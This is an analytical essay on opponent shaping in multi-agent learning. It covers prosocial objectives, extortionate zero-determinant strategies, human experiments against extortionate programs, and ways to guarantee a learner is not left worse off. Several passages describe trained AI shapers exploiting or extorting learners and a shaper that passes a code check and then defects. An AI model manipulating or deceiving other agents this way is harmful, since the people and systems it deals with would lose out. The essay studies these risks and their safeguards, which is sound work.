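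Giving the shaping agent a stake in the learner's welfare brought the combined payoff to 5.99 out of a possible 6 against a PPO learner in the prisoner's dilemma. Every outcome except mutual cooperation pays at most 4 in total, so both players must have cooperated in over 99% of rounds and received about 3 each. The result was the same whether the agent trained beforehand or learned both policies while playing.

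Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, the apple-picking game in which someone has to clean the river. The combined payoff was 14 for two PPO learners, 16 for a PPO learner paired with the switching agent, and 18 for one paired with the agent that was always kind. This ranking is tentative because the results varied between runs. But the switching agent attempted about twice as many zaps as the kind one, and a player frozen by a zap can't clean.

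Punishing a learner doesn't necessarily teach it anything, either. In their 2020 working draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché built an agent that maximises the sum of both payoffs but punishes the other player for one episode whenever a statistical test suggests that the other player isn't following a cooperative learning algorithm. Two copies of this agent learned to cooperate, but the agent and a naive learner ended up defecting against each other.

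A likely reason is that this agent tries either to cooperate or to punish for a whole episode, regardless of the learner's moves. A learner that only tries to raise its payoff within the episode therefore always does better by defecting. The agent avoids exploitation, but both players end up at the baseline.

### Why a higher average is not enough

A shaper with several learners can be given a stake in their average welfare. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) does this with four participants and a shaper called the mechanism. Each participant decides what fraction of an endowment to put into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and the mechanism decides how to divide it among the participants. The mechanism has no payoff of its own, and its reward is the participants' average payoff.

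Training used two nested loops. In the inner loop, simulated participants adjusted their contributions over ten learning steps, each trying to raise its own payoff under a fixed rule for dividing the fund. In the outer loop, the mechanism changed the rule to increase the reward it had collected over all ten steps, then started again with new participants. It repeated this 5,000 times. The same procedure also trained agents to maximise only their own payoff in 12 matrix games, so the procedure itself does not determine whose interests are served.

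Balaguer and colleagues then tested the mechanism on 236 groups of four people, who played for real money. Endowments were 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and each game lasted ten rounds. The average payoff was higher under the trained mechanism than when the fund was shared equally, at random, or in proportion to contributions. When someone dropped out, the researchers substituted random moves, which made up 39% of all responses, and later removed them from the analysis. The random moves still affected the payoffs of the people who stayed, and if those who were doing badly were more likely to leave, the average for the rest would be misleadingly high.

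Even with no dropouts, a higher average wouldn't show that each participant gained. Each unit contributed to the fund becomes 1.6, so the group's total payoff is its endowments plus 0.6 times its contributions. How the mechanism divides the fund affects that total only by changing how much people contribute.

If nobody contributes at first, the average payoff is 0.55. If everyone then contributes everything, the fund grows from 2.2 to 3.52 and the average rises to 0.88. The mechanism gets the same reward whether it divides the fund in proportion to contributions or equally. Proportional division gives the participants 1.6, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.48, so all four gain. Equal division gives each of them 0.88, so the richest participant loses 0.12.

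A participant who understands the game can avoid that loss by contributing nothing, which guarantees that she keeps her endowment. She can still do worse than she would have under another way of sharing the fund, which is the comparison the experiment makes. Balaguer and colleagues reported averages but no individual results, so their figures don't show how many people lost out. Morri and colleagues measured inequality in CleanUp-Lite and found that QMIX, a standard method that trains agents on their combined reward, reached a high total reward with a large gap between the two players.

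A weighted sum can fail even with only one learner. In Chicken, no weight w on the learner's payoff makes the shaper prefer that both drivers swerve, the outcome that gives each its baseline of 2. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3, so the total is 4 either way. When the learner swerves, the shaper's weighted sum is 2 + 2w if it also swerves and 3 + w if it goes straight, so it goes straight for any w below 1. The weight of 0.5 that was enough in the prisoner's dilemma therefore leaves the learner with 1 here. For any w above 1, the shaper most prefers to swerve while the learner goes straight, which leaves the shaper with 1. At w = 1, it is indifferent between all three outcomes.

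Clifton and Riché mention an alternative from bargaining theory, the Nash welfare function, which multiplies the two parties' gains over what each would get if they failed to agree. In Chicken, with the baseline of 2 as the no-agreement payoff, mutual swerving scores 0 × 0 = 0 and either lopsided outcome scores 1 × (−1) = −1. In the prisoner's dilemma, with a baseline of 1, mutual cooperation scores 2 × 2 = 4 and exploitation scores 3 × (−1) = −3. The product ranks the outcomes correctly in both games, but unlike a weighted sum, it needs someone to supply the baseline.

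### When the shaper misjudges the learner's payoff

All these objectives use the learner's payoff, which the shaper has to estimate outside a matrix game. Getting the scale of that payoff wrong has the same effect as changing w. If a designer sets w = 0.5 but the shaper's estimates are half the true size, the shaper takes the learner's payoffs to be 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Mutual cooperation then appears to be worth 3 + 0.75 = 3.75, less than the 4 from exploiting the learner, so the shaper exploits it.

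If the shaper's estimates of the learner's payoffs are ten times too large, a weight of w = 0.5 has the effect of a weight of 5. To the shaper, mutual cooperation then seems to be worth 3 + 15 = 18, and letting the learner defect against the shaper seems to be worth 20. With w = 0.5, the shaper prefers mutual cooperation to every other outcome only if its estimates are between two thirds and six times the true payoffs.

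Misjudging a single outcome can be worse, because raising w may not help. Suppose the shaper misses most of the harm it does and believes that a learner it exploits gets 2.5 instead of 0. At w = 1, it values exploitation at 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 and mutual cooperation at only 6, so it exploits the learner while believing it has raised the learner's payoff well above the baseline of 1. The shaper would prefer to cooperate only if w were above 2, and a weight that high would make it much less willing to punish a learner that defects.

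A rough estimate of the other party's interests can be good enough when both parties rank the outcomes the same way. Morri and colleagues changed one player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma to 9 for exploiting, 7 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −4 for cooperating alone. Two copies of their agent still learned to cooperate, even though each judged the other's interests by its own payoffs. They state that the method needs both players to have the same available moves and the same underlying logic to their payoffs. It would therefore be poor at estimating the interests of a learner with quite different goals.

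The contracts of Willis and colleagues don't need the estimate, because the parties hand over real earnings. They also give the learner a stake in the shaper's earnings. If each party keeps a little less than three quarters of its own earnings, cooperating is the better move for both in every round, without either having to punish the other. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the idea to games that unfold over many steps. But the contracts require an enforceable agreement and a currency that all parties value equally, so they can't cover many of the things a person could lose.

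They also need the stronger party to agree. Willis and colleagues point out that a self-interested owner may have no good reason to build concern for others into an agent. If the agent is a capable shaper, its owner may also have no good reason to sign a contract. In the experiments of Garcia Segura and colleagues, the unrestrained shaper earned 3.96 a round and the one with a bonus for mutual cooperation earned about 3.0, so an owner would give up nearly a quarter of the agent's earnings by adding the bonus.

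## If the learner may not end up worse off, how much can the shaper still take?

Setting a minimum payoff for the learner reduces the payoff to the shaper's owner much less than a bonus for mutual cooperation does, but it also helps the learner much less.

If the learner always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the shaper defects in a fraction p of rounds, the shaper averages 3 + p and the learner 3 − 3p. If the learner must average at least 1, the payoff from mutual defection, the shaper can raise p to 2/3. The shaper then averages 3.67 and the learner 1.00. No other way of playing earns the shaper more within that limit.

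Garcia Segura and colleagues' unrestrained shaper earned 3.96 and left its learner with 0.10, which is below the floor. Keeping to the floor would have reduced the shaper's earnings by only about 7%. The learner would have gained nothing over mutual defection, but the result would still count as a Pareto improvement because the shaper would have earned more. It would also be wasteful, with a joint total of 4.67 instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation, because the learner loses 3 points for each point the shaper gains by defecting against a cooperator.

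A learner that ends up with 1 whether or not it cooperates has no reason to cooperate, so in practice the shaper has to leave it slightly more than 1.

### How extortion works

Suppose the shaper cooperates with probability 0.6 after the learner has cooperated, and never after it has defected. If the learner cooperates in a fraction c of rounds, the shaper cooperates in 0.6c of them over a long game. Since cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 3, their average payoffs are

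shaper: 1 + 3c − 0.6c = 1 + 2.4c

learner: 1 + 3(0.6c) − c = 1 + 0.8c.

The shaper's gain over mutual defection is three times the learner's, whatever c is. The learner can't improve this ratio by choosing when to cooperate, because only the total amount of cooperation matters. Its best reply is to cooperate in every round. The shaper then defects in 40% of rounds (p = 0.4), and the payoffs are 3.4 for the shaper and 1.8 for the learner.

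This is a zero-determinant strategy, which means it fixes a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does (Press and Dyson, 2012, *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*). The table shows why it works. "Gain" means a player's payoff in the last round minus 1.

| Last round | Change in the shaper's chance of cooperating | Shaper's gain minus 3 × learner's gain |
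|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 to 0.6, or −0.4 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the shaper cooperated | 1 to 0, or −1 | −1 − 9 = −10 |
| Only the learner cooperated | 0 to 0.6, or +0.6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Both defected | 0 to 0, or no change | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Each number in the last column is ten times the change beside it. Over a long game the changes average zero, because a player's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The last column therefore averages zero too, which means the shaper's average gain is three times the learner's. Press and Dyson prove the general result with linear algebra by setting a determinant to zero, which gives the strategies their name. The algebra applies to any repeated game with two players and two moves, though the probabilities it requires don't always lie between 0 and 1. Press and Dyson also show that a learner with a longer memory can't change this relation.

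A shaper can choose a factor higher than 3. With a factor of 10, the shaper gets 3.58 and the learner gets 1.26. As the factor grows, these payoffs approach 3.67 and 1, the same split that the floor allows, and the learner's incentive to cooperate shrinks. Using somewhat different payoffs, Press and Dyson simulated ten learners that changed their strategies in small steps to raise their own payoff against a shaper with a factor of 5. All ten ended up cooperating fully, although there is no general proof that such learners always will. The extortion policies that Meulemans and colleagues found in their trained shapers resemble these strategies.

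Extortion with a factor of 3 passes the Pareto test against mutual defection, even while the learner is still learning, because the learner's payoff of 1 + 0.8c is never below 1. (In a short game the learner can fall slightly short, because the shaper may not reciprocate its last cooperative move.) The same strategy fails the test against mutual cooperation, leaving the learner 1.2 points worse off.

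Zero-determinant strategies also allow a kind of control that a floor on the learner's payoff would not prevent. If the shaper's probability of cooperating is higher by exactly 1/3 after the learner cooperates than after it defects, the learner's average payoff doesn't depend on its own moves. The shaper can set that payoff anywhere from 1 to 3. Press and Dyson point out that a player could then vary it slowly, according to some arbitrary property of the other's last thousand moves. A shaper could train a learner into almost any habit this way without ever taking its average payoff below 1.

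### People facing an extortionate program

The arithmetic assumes a learner that cares only about its own payoff. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested how people respond. They paired each of 60 biology students with one of four computer programs for 60 rounds. If both players cooperated, each got 30 cents, and if both defected, each got 10. If only one defected, the defector got 50 cents and the cooperator got nothing. The students did not know that they were playing a program or how long the game would last.

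Two of the programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous: they cooperated in the first round and after every round of mutual cooperation, and when payoffs fell below the mutual-cooperation level, the program's fell further than the student's. Against any of the four, a student would earn most by always cooperating.

Students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% with the generous ones. Full cooperation would have given the harsher extortioner about 37 cents a round and the student 19. The program averaged 19.2 cents, and the students' earnings work out to about 13 cents a round. On average, these students still earned more than the 10 cents for mutual defection, but most of the possible gain was lost. The generous programs earned 23.5 and 23.7 cents, more than either extortioner.

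Students also earned less when they refused to cooperate. Against the harsher extortioner, cooperating in 10% fewer rounds lowered the program's average payoff by 2.9 cents and the student's by 1.1 cents. Even so, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with only one of the 30 facing a generous program. More than half of all participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

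Two years later, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, asked whether the earlier students had needed more time or had reacted to the program as they would to an unfair person. They assigned 256 students to eight groups of 32, one for each combination of game length (60 or 500 rounds), program (extortionate or generous) and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. Payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, in the same proportions as before.

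Extortion did better than generosity only when the game was long and the students knew they were playing a computer. In those games the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26, although the students cooperated about equally often with both, in 68% and 65% of rounds. In the last 60 rounds the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than it would have got from constant mutual cooperation.

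The relations that the programs enforce imply that the students averaged about 1.65 points with the extortioner and 2.75 with the generous program. Both figures are above the mutual-defection payoff of 1, so a floor at that level would have allowed both programs.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. If so, telling people they are dealing with an AI system could make them easier to extort over a long relationship. It didn't have this effect in the 60-round games, where the two programs earned about the same.

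People have had mixed success extorting each other. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other but succeed only where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. Elsewhere, their attempts made cooperation break down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game than generous players, and came out ahead only because of a €10 bonus for outcompeting their partners.

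More power helps the shaper take more. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 players in the stronger position became extortioners. They averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the other 16. The extortioners' partners averaged 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the others' partners, so they earned over a quarter less than they would have with a fairer partner.

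### Rules for dividing the gain

A designer who wants more than a floor can add a rule about how the two parties share whatever they gain over the baseline. This is what several rules would cost the shaper in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, if the learner always cooperates and the shaper does as well for itself as the rule allows:

| Rule | Shaper | Learner | Cost to the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 1 only | 3.67 | 1.00 | none |
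| Learner gets at least a quarter of the joint gain | 3.40 | 1.80 | 0.27 |
| Learner gets at least a third | 3.29 | 2.14 | 0.38 |
| Equal gains | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.67 |

Guaranteeing the learner at least a quarter of the gains is equivalent to capping the extortion factor at 3. It reduces the shaper's earnings by about 7% and gives the learner 0.80 more than the floor does. Requiring equal gains reduces the shaper's earnings by 18% and triples the learner's payoff. The shaper loses little under these rules because exploitation is inefficient in this game. It would lose more in a game where it could take a point without destroying two others.

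Tit-for-tat enforces equal gains in this game because both players cooperate equally often over a long game. McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* that agents can also learn to enforce equal payoffs in more complicated games. They treat equal payoffs as a stand-in for fairness only when the two players' positions are interchangeable. If one player has much more at stake than the other, equal payoffs could be quite unfair. An equal-gains rule also has to leave the shaper some reason to look for gains, because mutual defection satisfies the rule with zero gains for both players.

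Generous strategies favor the learner more than equal gains do. The generous counterpart of the factor-3 extortioner always cooperates after the learner has cooperated, and cooperates with probability 0.4 after it has defected. The shaper then averages 0.6 + 2.4c and the learner 2.2 + 0.8c. If the learner always cooperates, both get 3, as with equal gains. Otherwise both get less than 3, and the shaper's shortfall is three times the learner's.

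Against a learner that always cooperates with either strategy, a generous shaper therefore earns 0.4 less per round than an extortionate one. But extortion earns more only if it reduces the learner's cooperation by less than 17 percentage points. Students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment cooperated 33 points less with extortioners, while students in Wang and colleagues' experiment cooperated slightly more with them in long games where they knew their opponent was a computer. The payoffs in these experiments differed slightly from those used here, so the break-even points did too, but generosity was still the better strategy in the first case and extortion in the second. Whether a shaper's owner loses money through generosity therefore depends on how the learner reacts to unfairness.

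A generous shaper also risks ending up worse off. If the learner cooperates in fewer than one round in six, the shaper's average payoff falls below 1, and the outcome fails the Pareto test.

### Is a floor enough?

One argument for requiring only the floor is that checking it takes less information. You need the learner's payoff and its baseline, both on the learner's own scale. To apply a rule about shares, you have to put the two parties' gains in common units, which is hard if the shaper gains revenue and the learner gains free time.

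Share rules can also block changes that would help the learner. Suppose the only available improvement gives the shaper 5 more points and the learner 1 more. The learner's share of the gain is one sixth, so a rule requiring at least a quarter would block the change, and the learner would miss out on the extra point. The shaper could meet the minimum by giving the learner half a point, but many gains can't be transferred.

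Some evidence suggests that tolerating extortion can help a population. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) simulated populations in which players tended to copy strategies that earned more. Extortioners helped these populations escape from mutual defection, and in large populations generous strategies then replaced them. When the researchers removed strategies close to extortion, average payoffs fell for every population size they tried. But extortion gave way because the players could change strategy. A shaper whose owner keeps it extortionate wouldn't necessarily become generous.

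The split matters partly because pushing the learner from mutual cooperation down to the floor gains the shaper 0.67 points but reduces the joint payoff by 1.33. Extortion also depends on the other side giving in. When two extortioners using the strategy described above meet, any cooperation between them soon dies out and each gets 1, an outcome that a floor also permits.

A shaper that holds the learner exactly at the floor leaves no room for error, either. If the learner's true baseline is 1.2 but someone has estimated it at 1, the learner ends up worse off even though the constraint is satisfied. Under the quarter-share rule, the learner would still get 1.8 in this game. This seems to me a stronger reason for a reasonable margin than for equal division.

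This matters most where the game allows many ways to split the gains. If only one improvement is available, a designer can sensibly ask only that the learner not end up worse off.

### More players, and people outside the game

A group's total can rise even as one member loses, as with the common fund of Balaguer and colleagues. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended opponent shaping to groups of three to five. It used four games in which players repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, and each trial ran for 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds. Total welfare was usually higher with one shaper in the group than with naive learners alone, but the advantage shrank as groups grew. The shaper exploited the others in every three-player game.

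The effect of adding shapers depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, total welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and it fell when they became the majority. In Snowdrift, where one player has to clear a road that everyone uses, more shapers raised total welfare because it became easier to settle which naive learner would shovel. More shapers did not raise welfare in the Stag Hunt or the tragedy of the commons, the two games that needed most players to cooperate.

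The payoffs help to explain the prisoner's dilemma result. In this version, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives every other player 2. Take the extreme case of a group of five in which all the shapers defect and all the naive learners cooperate. These are the gains compared with everyone defecting:

| Shapers | Naive learners | Gain per shaper | Gain per learner | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
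| 1 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 28 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 7 |

With one shaper, even the exploited learners gain, because they benefit from each other's cooperation. With four shapers and one learner, the total payoff is still higher than if everyone defected, but the learner is worse off. A rule that learners may not end up worse off therefore has to apply to each learner separately.

A single player has a harder time extorting a larger group, according to *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*. Players can make up for this by acting together. *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (2014) shows that larger alliances can enforce more extortionate terms on everyone else.

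The people who lose may be outside the game, like the buyers who pay more when one seller teaches another to keep prices up. If the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 are the two sellers' profits, this raises their combined profit from 2 (1 each) to 6 (3 each). The extra 4 comes from buyers if the sellers sell as much as before, but if some buyers go without, buyers as a group lose more than the sellers gain.

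Dividing the gain equally between the sellers is worse for buyers. A seller that extorts its rival with a factor of 3 undercuts it in 40% of rounds, so buyers can get a low price in those rounds, and the sellers' combined profit is 5.2. When the sellers gain equally, both prices stay high in every round and the combined profit is 6.

A floor for buyers, set at what they would have under competition, would rule out both arrangements. But a floor for everyone affected would also rule out much harmless influence. For example, a shaper that teaches a supplier to deliver on time may win customers from a competitor, who is then worse off. Competition law already generally allows a firm to take customers by offering better service, but forbids it to fix prices with a rival.

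## How could the learner be guaranteed not to lose?

A floor on the learner's payoff protects the learner only if something enforces it. A designer could enforce it through the shaper's training, through payments, through commitments both parties make in advance, or through a strategy that ties the two payoffs together.

### A penalty that rises while the learner is losing

Someone training a shaper can penalise it for breaching the floor and let the size of the penalty adjust itself. As before, ψ stands for the shaper's parameters, S and L for the two payoffs per round, and L₀ for the learner's baseline. After each trial, the trainer makes two updates:

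ψ ← ψ + β ∇[S + λL]

λ ← max(0, λ + η(L₀ − L)).

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to ψ, the step sizes are β and η, and λ is a multiplier that starts at zero. The first update is ordinary training with a prosocial term, except that λ replaces the fixed weight w. The second raises λ while the learner is below its floor and lowers it while the learner is above, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right weight.

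This example uses a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, a learner that always cooperates, a floor of 1, and η set to 0.1. The shaper always switches to whatever currently scores best, so it exploits the learner as long as λ is below 1/3. The learner gets 0 each time, so λ rises by 0.1 per trial, from 0 to 0.4 after four trials. The shaper then cooperates and the learner gets 3, which is 2 above the floor, so λ drops to 0.2 and the shaper exploits the learner for two more trials. The learner's payoffs then repeat the pattern 3, 0, 0. They average exactly 1, while the shaper averages 3.67, the most it can earn under that floor.

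The learner meets its floor on average but falls below it in two trials out of three. If the trainer freezes the policy at an arbitrary point, the finished shaper has a two-in-three chance of leaving its learners with nothing. Real shapers change more gradually, which should make the swings smaller, but the trainer still has to test the final policy separately.

The learner also never recovers what it lost in the first four trials. With η at 0.01, that period would last 34 trials. The loss is harmless if the learners are simulated copies, but not if they are customers.

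A floor on the average can also shift the losses onto the weakest learners. If a third of learners cooperate only with a partner that reciprocates and the rest always cooperate, the shaper can cooperate with the first group, exploit the second, and still meet the constraint. A separate multiplier for each group would prevent this, but only if the trainer can tell the groups apart.

The trainer has to measure L₀ in separate runs without shaping, because shaping affects the learner's payoff. If the floor were the learner's recent average, the shaper could gradually lower it. Payoffs vary between runs without shaping. In Chicken, the learner gets 3 in about half of them and 1 in the others, so an average over 25 runs has a standard error of 0.2. Adding a safety margin to the floor doesn't help in Chicken, because the two players' payoffs never add up to more than 4, so any margin for the learner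 would push the shaper below its own baseline.

None of the shaping experiments described earlier trained the shaper under such a constraint, so there is little evidence about how well the constraint would work against a learner that keeps adapting.

### Paying the learner to change

Payments can make a designer's preferred outcome the better choice for the learner. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026), a mediator watches a repeated game and pays players according to their moves, but can't fine them. The players may use any learning algorithm whose external regret per round tends to zero. The mediator picks a target equilibrium and tries to steer the players to it while its average payment also shrinks to zero.

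The payment has two parts. A player gets a small bonus b whenever it plays its target move. It also gets compensation, as large as the whole range of payoffs, whenever it plays its target move and someone else doesn't. If the target in the Stag Hunt is for both players to hunt the stag, a player's payoffs become:

| | Partner hunts the stag | Partner hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt the stag** | 4 + b | 0 + 4 + b |
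| **Hunt hares** | 3 | 1 |

Hunting the stag is now better whatever the partner does. Once both players hunt it, the mediator pays only the bonus and no compensation. The longer the game will last, the smaller the mediator can make the bonus.

But the bonus can't be too small, or the learners would have little reason to move. Zhang and colleagues balance the two aims so that their bound on the average payment falls with the fourth root of the number of rounds, which means that halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. For two players whose total regret after T rounds is √T, the bound is still 18% of the payoff range after a million rounds, although Zhang and colleagues didn't try to tighten it.

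The total payment therefore keeps growing, and the paper proves that no fixed total budget is enough. The proof constructs two learners that stay in a bad equilibrium unless the payments make leaving it worthwhile, and they collect more than half a point each time they leave. After an opening phase, a budget of 10 can therefore move them in at most 20 rounds, and they spend the rest of the game in the bad equilibrium. They still count as no-regret learners because a few poor rounds have little effect on the average over a long game. Ordinary learners would probably keep hunting the stag without payment once both had started.

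The compensation also protects a learner during the transition. A player that hunts the stag before its partner does gets 4 + b instead of 0. More generally, a player that plays its target move never gets less than its payoff in the target equilibrium.

But the mediator chooses that equilibrium, and it may be worse for the learner than the baseline. In Chicken, one driver going straight while the other swerves is an equilibrium, so the mediator can steer the players to it and leave the one who swerves with a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

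It can even make both worse off. Zhang and colleagues discuss a game in which two players get 1 each if they choose the same move and −1 each if they don't. Left alone, they would normally learn to match and get 1 each. Suppose the mediator can also recommend moves, and chooses each player's recommendation by a separate coin flip. Neither player can then gain by ignoring the advice if the other follows it, because the other's move is random. Zhang and colleagues' results imply that payments whose average shrinks toward zero over time can keep both players following the advice, with an average payoff of 0.

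Steering is guaranteed to be a Pareto improvement only if the mediator must choose a target that gives every player at least their baseline payoff. This requirement rules out steering at low cost in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. To sustain cooperation, the mediator would have to pay each player more than 1 point a round indefinitely. The mediator also has to know the players' payoffs and a bound on their regret.

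The shaper can make the payments itself, as in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024). In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the shaper pays the learner slightly more than 1 each time it cooperates. The learner then does better by cooperating and the shaper by defecting, so the shaper ends with just under 3 and the learner with just over 1. Both gain over mutual defection, which gives each of them 1, but the shaper takes almost all of the gain. Teaching cooperation with tit-for-tat would have given both players 3, so the shaper would have done at least as well that way.

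Kolumbus and colleagues prove that payments in two-player games always result in Pareto improvements over the same game without payments, because a payment has to appeal to both players. Third parties don't have this protection. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders can pay each other to bid low, which can reduce the seller's revenue to almost nothing.

### Improving on whatever would have happened

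A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the parties' strategies that leaves nobody worse off, whatever those strategies would have been. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed the idea for people who delegate a game to representatives and can't predict how the representatives will play. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties about to fight over territory. They could tell their representatives to accept a lottery instead, in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

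In the version they study, the parties' representatives are computer programs that can read each other's code. Let p be the programs the parties would have used by default, and f(p) the programs they use instead. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p, each party does at least as well under f(p) as under p, and for some p at least one party does better.

Their worked example is two AI assistants arranging a meeting between the people they represent. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second. Slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting and both people get 0. An assistant that can renegotiate goes through these steps:

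1. It checks whether the other assistant's code also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
2. It works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It looks up the outcome it would accept instead. Here, any failure to agree becomes slot 3, and an agreed slot stays the same.
4. If the other assistant has the same replacement, both carry it out. Otherwise, it does what its default would have done.

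If each assistant would by default insist on its own person's favourite slot, both people now get 1 instead of 0. If the second assistant would have given in, the meeting is still in slot 1 and the payoffs stay at 3 and 1.

A party might worry that being willing to renegotiate weakens its bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if players don't expect others to punish that willingness, and prefer to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff, they will always choose some program that renegotiates. Under similar assumptions, each party can secure at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, those where neither party can do better without the other doing worse. This minimum is 1 in the scheduling example. It is also 1 in Chicken, which is below the learner's baseline of 2, and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, because full exploitation is efficient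 in this sense.

A safe Pareto improvement does not help a learner that the shaper has already taught to accept exploitation. The learner's default is then to cooperate with a defector, and any change that helped it would leave the shaper worse off. To protect the learner, the parties have to settle their defaults before the shaping begins.

A weaker learner would struggle to meet the other requirements. A naive learner can't read its partner's code because it sees only its partner's moves, and it can't commit to a program because each update changes its behaviour. A neural network's parameters also aren't readable in the required way. The second step would involve simulating how the learner would have developed without the shaper, which again requires estimating the baseline.

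A learner that can't check its partner's code follows its default and loses nothing. But a learner that relies on a check can lose if the shaper can fool it. Suppose the default in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection and the replacement is mutual cooperation. A shaper that passes the check and then defects gets 4, and the learner gets 0 instead of 1. A learner that can't check reliably therefore needs someone else to enforce the agreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention blockchain contracts that carry out conditional commitments automatically. Such a contract could bind a fixed program, but writing one for a system that is still learning would be much harder.

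### Tying the payoffs together

Zero-determinant strategies enforce a relationship between the two payoffs without any commitment from the learner. McAvoy and colleagues extend them to games whose state changes over time, and let the shaper find the strategy by training.

For equal payoffs, let G be the shaper's payoff in a round minus the learner's. The shaper trains its strategy alongside a helper function h, which assigns a number to each of its moves in each state. After every round, it adjusts both to reduce the error

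| G − h(now) + δ h(next) + (1 − δ) h(start) |,

where δ is the chance that the game continues, and h(next) and h(start) are averages over the moves its strategy would choose in the next round and in the first. If this error is zero in every situation, the expected payoffs are equal over the whole game, because the h(next) of each round cancels the h(now) of the following one.

Tit-for-tat is a simple case. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, G is 4 if only the shaper defects, −4 if only the learner defects, and 0 otherwise. Here h is 4 when the shaper defects and 0 when it cooperates, and the game is so long that δ is almost 1 and the last term disappears. If only the shaper defects, it cooperates in the next round, so the error is 4 − 4 + 0 = 0. If only the learner defects, the shaper defects in the next round, so the error is −4 − 0 + 4 = 0.

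McAvoy and colleagues trained such a shaper against 100 random opponents, one after another, in games that averaged 100 rounds. After training, its payoff in the prisoner's dilemma was close to its opponent's whatever the opponent did. The results were similar in a game that alternated between two states, each favouring a different player. In another game, players could contribute nothing, a moderate amount or a large amount. Each player earned 2 if both contributed a moderate amount, but only 1.5 if both contributed a large amount. The trained shaper made moderate contributions the most profitable choice for a selfish opponent.

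They also tested a shaper against a selfish learner in a prisoner's dilemma with long gaps between the rounds that counted. Average payoffs over 100 runs rose, but slowly. Some pairs soon reached mutual cooperation, while others made little progress. In a slow run they examined, the shaper's strategy already rewarded cooperation, but the learner hadn't learned to cooperate. A weak learner may therefore not get an improvement even when one is available.

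Equal payoffs also don't always keep the learner from falling below its baseline. In the prisoner's dilemma they do, because equal long-run payoffs can't be below 1. In Chicken, they can be as low as −5, which happens when a shaper that copies the learner's last move keeps crashing into a learner that keeps going straight.

Fixing the learner's payoff at a chosen level would be a more direct guarantee where the game allows it, but the learner would then have no reason to cooperate. These relations hold for expected payoffs over a whole game, after the shaper has finished training. To learn them, the shaper has to see the learner's reward in every round.

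### Keeping to a floor that nobody can observe

Outside a laboratory, the shaper may see only the learner's actions, not its payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) showed in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that a player can't, in general, reach its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner with unknown payoffs, even if it knows that those payoffs are one of two possibilities. Whatever method the player uses, some no-regret learner will keep it well short of that value in one of the two cases.

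Some learners reveal more about their payoffs. If each player has two moves and the learner always shifts towards the better reply to the shaper's last choice, the shaper can search for the point at which the learner changes direction. In larger games, a shaper that knows the learner's update rule and step sizes may also be able to reconstruct most of the payoffs.

But two things remain hidden. One is the overall scale of the payoffs. The other is any amount that depends only on the shaper's move, because it is the same for all the learner's options and so has no effect on which one it picks. The second gap is a serious problem for anyone trying to respect a floor. Compare the learner in the usual prisoner's dilemma with a reluctant learner that would rather the shaper defected:

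| | Usual learner cooperates | Usual learner defects | Reluctant learner cooperates | Reluctant learner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shaper cooperates** | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Shaper defects** | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Both learners gain 1 by defecting, so they respond the same way to any fixed mix of moves. Teaching mutual cooperation raises the usual learner's payoff from 1 to 3, but lowers the reluctant learner's from 6 to 3.

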